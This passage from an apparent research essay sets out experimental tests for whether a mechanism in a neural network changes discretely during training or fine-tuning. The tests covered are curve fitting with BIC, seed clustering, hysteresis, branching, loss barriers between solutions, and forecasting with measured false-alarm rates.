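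Their experiment closest to fine-tuning used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model. They replaced its last attention layer and its readout with random numbers 80 times, and trained each resulting copy further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, and the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When the questions made up more than 20% of the data, all 80 copies scored about 25% or better. At 10%, the copies also split into two groups by their loss on the questions (p < 0.001), but not by their loss on the training data.

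The lower group consisted of copies that hadn't learned to reply in the multiple-choice format, so much of the difference between the groups reflects format rather than knowledge. Randomising part of a model is also far more drastic than ordinary fine-tuning. The scores come only from finished models, so they don't show whether copies in the upper group improved suddenly or gradually.

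## What would show that a mechanism changed discretely?

A change in mechanism can be called discrete, in a testable sense, if there are two separate kinds of solution, training runs pass between them without settling in the middle, and the boundary between them gets sharper as the system grows. No change is literally discrete, because each training step moves the weights only slightly. A mechanism that seems to appear all at once has passed through partly formed versions, even if only for a few steps. Networks are also finite, and finite systems have no true phase transitions.

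### One equation, two kinds of change

*Cusp Catastrophe Regression and Its Application in Public Health and Behavioral Research* uses an equation that can produce either kind of change:

dY/dt = a + bY − Y³.

Suppose Y is the strength of a mechanism, and a is a setting such as the share of training examples that reward it. The number b describes the network and the task, and stays fixed. A researcher slowly raises a, letting Y settle at each value, and then lowers it again. Y settles at:

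| a | b = −3 | b = 3, a rising | b = 3, a falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.82 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −0.32 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0.32 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

With b = −3, Y has one settled value for each a and moves smoothly through zero as a changes. With b = 3, Y never settles between −1 and 1. It stays negative until a passes 2, then climbs to the positive side and doesn't return until a falls below −2.

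Y still passes through intermediate values when b = 3, and a detailed enough recording would show a smooth curve. The steepness of one curve is therefore weak evidence of a discrete change. It is more informative to check whether independent runs avoid intermediate values, and whether the result at a given setting depends on how that setting was reached. Noise and random seeds blur both signs in a small system, so the effect of system size matters too.

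### Choosing a measure and saving enough checkpoints

Researchers can compute hundreds of quantities from a network's weights and activity, and some will change sharply near any given step by chance. So they should choose the measure, and the level that counts as a change, before looking at the run. The measure should be continuous and come from inside the model, since scoring rules and the softmax can produce jumps even when the mechanism changes gradually. Ideally, an earlier experiment has shown that altering the measured quantity alters the model's behaviour.

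The threshold used to date a change also needs care. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) at first dated each change to when a score reached half its maximum in that run. A late outlier in one model made this rule fail, so Howe switched to absolute thresholds.

The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely we can measure the speed of a change. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia models, each with 154 checkpoints. After step 512, the next checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and many abilities begin to appear around step 1,000. In the original Pythia models, Howe found that a score for induction heads rose from 0.019 at one checkpoint to 0.93 at the next, about 490 steps later, but the change could have taken 10 of those steps or nearly all of them.

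Fine-tuning runs are short, so researchers can often repeat one with the same seed and data order and save the model every step or two around the change. If the change spreads over a dozen of these checkpoints, they can measure how many steps it took. If it still falls between two neighbouring checkpoints, they know only that it took no more steps than separate those checkpoints.

### Fitting a step, a slope and an S-curve

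With enough checkpoints, researchers can compare different descriptions of the same curve. A straight line stands for steady change, a step for an instant jump, and a logistic curve (an S-shape) for a change with a measurable width. More flexible curves always fit at least as well as simpler versions of themselves, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion,

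BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,

where n is the number of measurements, k is the number of values the curve has to fit, and RSS is the sum of the squared errors. The lowest score wins.

In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2023) used this kind of comparison on 99 people who judged the direction of moving dots. Partway through, the colour of the dots began to reveal the right answer, but nobody told the participants. An S-curve described their accuracy better than a line or a step. To decide which improvements were unusually sudden, they compared the slope of each participant's curve with those of 20 people for whom colour never became useful. In 49 of the 99 participants, the slope was steeper than in any of the controls.

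A control group like this would be useful in fine-tuning. It could consist of runs on data that should not change the mechanism. The sharpest bend in those runs would show how sudden a change can look by chance.

Löwe and colleagues also trained 99 networks on a version of the task. Each network had two inputs, one for motion and one for colour, with a gate multiplying each input. Many switched to using colour as suddenly as people did, although they learned by ordinary small gradient steps throughout. They had been learning about colour while its gate was nearly closed, so that learning had little effect on their answers at first. A steep S-curve therefore doesn't require a separate, sudden kind of learning. The smooth two-weight equation of Saxe and colleagues also produces this shape.

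### Hidden states and forks

Researchers can use a hidden Markov model to look for stages in many measurements at once. In this model, a run is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical measurements, and has a fixed probability of moving from one state to another at each checkpoint. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, fitted such models to 14 summaries of a network's weights, such as their overall size and spread. They used 40 seeds per task and chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion.

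On addition modulo 113, some runs went straight from the initial state to the one in which they generalised, while slower runs first passed through one or two "detour" states. The share of time that a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in when it generalised. These shares were calculated from complete runs, so the result is not a forecast.

The method can't show that the states are real, because it assumes they exist. Hu and colleagues found that an image classifier's training was smooth and hardly depended on the random seed, yet the method still divided it into a sequence of states. Forks are more informative, since they show that similar runs can take different routes. But whether forks appeared also depended on the network's design and training settings. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation (which rescales a network's internal activity) and used smaller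 batches, the networks learned modular addition about 30 times faster and all followed the same route. Removing two stabilising parts from the image classifier created a fork.

### How the width changes

If the process is smooth, halving the learning rate should roughly double both the number of steps before the rise and the number of steps the rise takes. If noise has to push the network over a barrier, the wait before the rise should vary greatly between seeds, and it may lengthen by far more than the rise.

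Howe varied the learning rate in small transformers learning induction. Halving it made the gap between the appearance of previous-token attention and the ability to copy 2.27 times as long. But across runs whose total learning times differed threefold, the attention consistently appeared about 84% of the way through the time the model took to learn to copy. This looks like one process running at different speeds, although it doesn't exclude a second stable state.

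Changing the size of the system tests the physicist's meaning of a phase transition. Bi and colleagues did this for modular addition with 50 seeds at each combination of the modulus p and the training fraction. They varied p because it enlarges the task while leaving the network alone, whereas changing the network's width or depth produces a different kind of system. One of their statistics was

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

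where m is the order parameter and the brackets mean an average over seeds. U is 2/3 when every seed gives the same m, and it falls as the seeds spread out. If there is a common boundary, the curves of U for different values of p should cross at the same training fraction. In the more detailed of two experiments they crossed close to 0.42.

Another test is whether the peak in variation between seeds keeps growing with the size of the system, as it does at a true transition, or levels off, as it does at a smooth crossover. Bi and colleagues found that a formula for continued growth fitted much better than one for levelling off, though they tried only one levelling-off formula. They also looked for two coexisting states and found conflicting evidence. For the two largest primes, U became negative, which can happen when a few seeds lie far from the rest, but the distribution of seeds still had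 a single peak. A boundary can therefore sharpen with size without clear evidence of a jump between two states.

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related prediction that the width of the grokking transition in time should shrink as a fixed power of p. In 350 runs, the rescaling that best aligned the learning curves was close to the predicted one.

Such tests need many runs. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) trained ten seeds for each combination of three model sizes and three weight decay strengths, and describes this as too few for a full test. Fine-tuning also lacks an obvious counterpart to p. Researchers could enlarge a family of tasks, for example by adding more facts of the same kind, but comparing a small language model with a large one changes far more than size.

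### Two clusters or one broad spread

If a network has two separate solutions available, runs that differ only in their seed should fall into two groups when the training setting is near the boundary between those solutions, with few runs in between. If the mechanism changes gradually, the runs should form one group whose centre moves as the setting changes.

The two groups of models in Zhao and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format. In their experiment on English grammar, the difference is closer to one of mechanism. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark will run", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gives "Will the dog that can bark run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" Both rules fitted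 the training questions but gave different answers on the test questions.

When 10% of the other training sentences had a structure that encourages the correct rule, the 80 seeds split between scores of 0% and 80–100%. When 90% had that structure, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks trained on the same data formed a single group around 70%, so only the larger networks split into low and high scores.

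Hartigan's dip test checks whether such a split could be due to chance. It measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and that of the closest distribution with a single peak. The six-layer networks' split was significant by this test, and it remained when Zhao and colleagues used loss instead of accuracy.

The choice of scale still matters, because probabilities can pile up at both ends even when the logits have a single peak. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the difference between their logits is normally distributed across seeds with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. Then 29% of the runs give the first answer a probability below 0.1, and another 29% give it a probability above 0.9. Researchers should also check for clusters in the logits or in an internal measure. They should train the lower group for longer too, because runs that merely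 switch late can look like a second kind of solution.

Van der Wal and colleagues found little sign that runs split into two groups in ordinary pretraining. They compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seeds mostly reached the same stages at about the same time, except in two runs of the largest model, where the loss spiked. These results don't rule out a discrete change that every run makes at about the same point in training. Ten seeds can also miss a rare outcome. If one run in ten ended in a second state, a set of ten would contain no example 35% of the time.

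### Reaching the same setting by two routes

In the equation with b = 3, Y can settle at either −1.73 or 1.73 when a = 0, depending on its earlier value. To look for this kind of hysteresis in fine-tuning, researchers would bring models to the same final setting from both sides, with the same number of steps before and after the switch, and then keep training until the measure stops changing. The two sets of models should converge if there is only one state, but if there are two, they should stay apart over a range of settings and agree outside it.

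The matching matters because a longer route can also increase ordinary forgetting, as in Pollanen's test of preference training. The reference model, learning-rate schedule and answer length should match as well.

### Intervening and branching

Changing when a mechanism forms shows whether the behaviour depends on it. Olsson and colleagues did this for induction heads, using smeared keys to make them form earlier. But speeding up a gradual process would also make its effects appear earlier, so this intervention identifies a cause without showing that the change was discrete.

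A more direct test would start a network midway through the change and see where it goes. When a = 0 and b = 3, Y moves to 1.73 if it starts at 0.1 and to −1.73 if it starts at −0.1. With b = −3, it returns to 0 from either side. In a real network, researchers can branch several runs from a checkpoint saved halfway through the change and vary only the order of the data. If there are two states, branches that start near the boundary should split between them, whereas on a continuum they should end close together.

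Barez and colleagues describe earlier experiments that branched runs in this way. Copies that separated early in training could end in different low-loss regions, while those that separated later tended to end in solutions joined by a straight path of low loss. Branching at many checkpoints can therefore show roughly when the region a run will end in becomes fixed.

### Barriers between solutions

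To test whether two models lie in the same region, researchers mix their weights in different proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, the height of the barrier is the largest value of

L(sθ₁ + (1 − s)θ₂) − [sL(θ₁) + (1 − s)L(θ₂)]

for s between 0 and 1. If the models have losses of 0.30 and 0.34 and the equal mixture has a loss of 0.80, the barrier is at least 0.48. Two models with a barrier close to zero are linearly mode connected.

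Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, applied this to ordinary fine-tuning. They compared copies of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classifier. Some relied on shared words, so they would wrongly accept that "The nurse thanked the driver" implies "The driver thanked the nurse". Others used sentence structure. Models with similar strategies were well connected, but barriers separated models with different strategies.

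The separation often grew during training. On a related task, detecting paraphrases, models near the centre of a group became more firmly part of it, while those near the edge could drift to the other group. This is good evidence that fine-tuning the same pretrained model can produce separate kinds of solution. But the groups weren't completely uniform, since models near the edge behaved a little more like the other group. Comparing seeds also doesn't show that a single run switches suddenly from one strategy to another.

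In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) conjecture that if a barrier remains between two models after their neurons are reordered to match, the models must differ in mechanism. Their experiments support this. They count two models as mechanistically similar if their performance withstands the same changes to the input. For example, they trained some image classifiers on pictures with a small box whose position revealed the answer, and others on pictures without it. Moving the box at random hurt only the models that had learned to use it.

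Two models can use different mechanisms even when there is no loss barrier between them. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the two inputs are always equal in the training data. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the first input, and one with weights (0, 1) uses only the second. Every weighted average of the two models gives the same answers on the training data, so there is no barrier. But the two models would give different answers on data where x₁ and x₂ differ.

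Two solutions with a barrier on the straight path between them can still be connected by a curved path of low loss. Lubana and colleagues easily found such curves between the classifiers that used the box and those that didn't, and training might follow one. A barrier between checkpoints from before and after a change is therefore evidence that the mechanism differs, but researchers still need the other tests to show that it changed discretely.

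### Predicting a change before it happens

Prediction is the hardest test because researchers can't adjust the measure to fit the result. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that the rise in curvature seen before networks grok modular arithmetic also precedes grokking on two sequence tasks, at every learning rate tried.

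A signal that comes before every change may also appear when no change follows. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the standard warning signs but never have a critical transition. A useful forecast therefore needs a predicted time for the change, a margin of error, and a false-alarm rate measured on runs in which the change never happens.

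Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to predict at what level of pretraining an ability would appear without fine-tuning. They described accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a point E, then rising in a straight line:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

Fine-tuning on a task made weaker models improve at it, and more examples moved E further towards weaker models. They fitted the relationship

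E = k(log D)^c + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and the other letters are constants. To predict the result without fine-tuning, they extended this curve down to the handful of examples in a prompt.

Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights to predict where larger models would begin to improve. They could do this with models trained on up to 4.3 times less compute for the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and 3.9 times less for a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1.9 and 2.3 times less for two other benchmarks. The larger models already existed, so they could test these predictions on held-out results. They also forecast that the ability to solve a hard programming benchmark would appear in a Llama 2 model of about 325 billion weights, but they had no such model to test this on.

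This is evidence that the onset of an ability follows a regular pattern across models, but not that the change is discrete, because the formula has a sharp corner built in. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up an internal change or brings out an ability that is already there.

Howe forecast when individual runs would learn to copy repeated text. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, copying appeared a median of 975 steps after attention to the previous token passed a set level. Howe then fixed a rule, that copying would appear 825–1,125 steps after that point, and tested it on new runs. The rule held in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language. A threshold on the training loss ranked the original runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

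For ten control runs, Howe built another language in which attention to the previous token was useful on its own, then prevented copying from developing. The alarm went off falsely in all ten. When the rule also required an early improvement in behaviour, it gave no false alarms in any of the 33 control runs. With that many runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

The fixed interval also depended on the learning rate, so Howe replaced it with a proportion, predicting that copying would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the alarm occurred. This held in all five new runs at an untried learning rate. These are real forecasts, but they concern one ability with a known precursor in small models. A different measure, which required no knowledge of the mechanism, had seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead but then failed on new runs.

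*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) also tests a detector on fresh seeds and argues that warning times mean little without the false-alarm rate. Its test set had 5 runs that grokked and 12 that didn't. A detector that raised no false alarms in those 12 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 22%.

### Putting one run through the tests

Suppose developers fine-tune a model for 600 steps on data in which 40% of the examples reward a new way of answering. Before they start, they choose a measure m of the strength of the attention pattern behind this way of answering, scaled so that m is 0 in the pretrained model and 1 at the end of a pilot run. They save a checkpoint every 50 steps. At step 300, m is 0.01, and at step 350 it is 0.99.

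They repeat the run and save 76 checkpoints between steps 250 and 400. Now they can see m rise from 0.1 to 0.9 over 24 steps, centred on step 325. The three curves fit as follows:

| Curve | Values to fit | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 2.51 | −251 |
| Step | 3 | 0.90 | −324 |
| S-curve | 4 | 0.029 | −581 |

The S-curve fit best by a wide margin. The change was fast but took a measurable time, and halving the learning rate moved the midpoint to about step 650 and widened the rise to 48 steps. Both results are consistent with either reading. Midpoints scattered from step 400 to step 3,000 would have suggested that noise was pushing the model over a barrier.

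The developers then look for a mixture near the boundary. With 20% of the examples rewarding the new way of answering, the average final m is 0.5. Further experiments around this point could separate the two readings:

| Experiment | Result favouring gradual change | Result favouring two states |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seeds at 20%, sorted into five equal ranges of m from 0 to 1 | 1, 9, 20, 9 and 1 runs | 19, 1, 0, 1 and 19 runs |
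| Switch to 20% after 600 steps at 0% or at 40% | m of 0.35 and 0.62 after 600 more steps, then 0.49 and 0.51 after 2,400 | m of 0.05 and 0.95 at both points |
| 20 branches from a checkpoint with m = 0.5, continued at 20% | all end between 0.4 and 0.6 | 9 end near 0 and 11 near 1 |
| Range of mixtures over which average m goes from 0.1 to 0.9, for three sizes of task | 12, 12 and 11 percentage points | 12, 6 and 3 percentage points |

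Mixed results would also be informative. If the seeds form two clusters but the two routes converge after 2,400 steps, the runs in the lower cluster probably hadn't finished changing. If the boundary sharpens with size but the seeds form a single group, the change may resemble a continuous transition, like a magnet losing its magnetisation as it warms. A loss barrier between the two clusters would be evidence that their mechanisms differ, and the developers could check this by changing the inputs that each mechanism is supposed to use.

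Finally, they could use half of the runs at 40% to set a forecasting rule and test it on 20 new seeds, along with 20 control runs whose data never reward the new way of answering. If the rule predicted 18 of the 20 changes within its stated margin and raised no false alarms, they would have good evidence of a precursor. They would still need the other experiments to show that the change was discrete, because steady growth is easier to forecast than a jump that random noise sets off.
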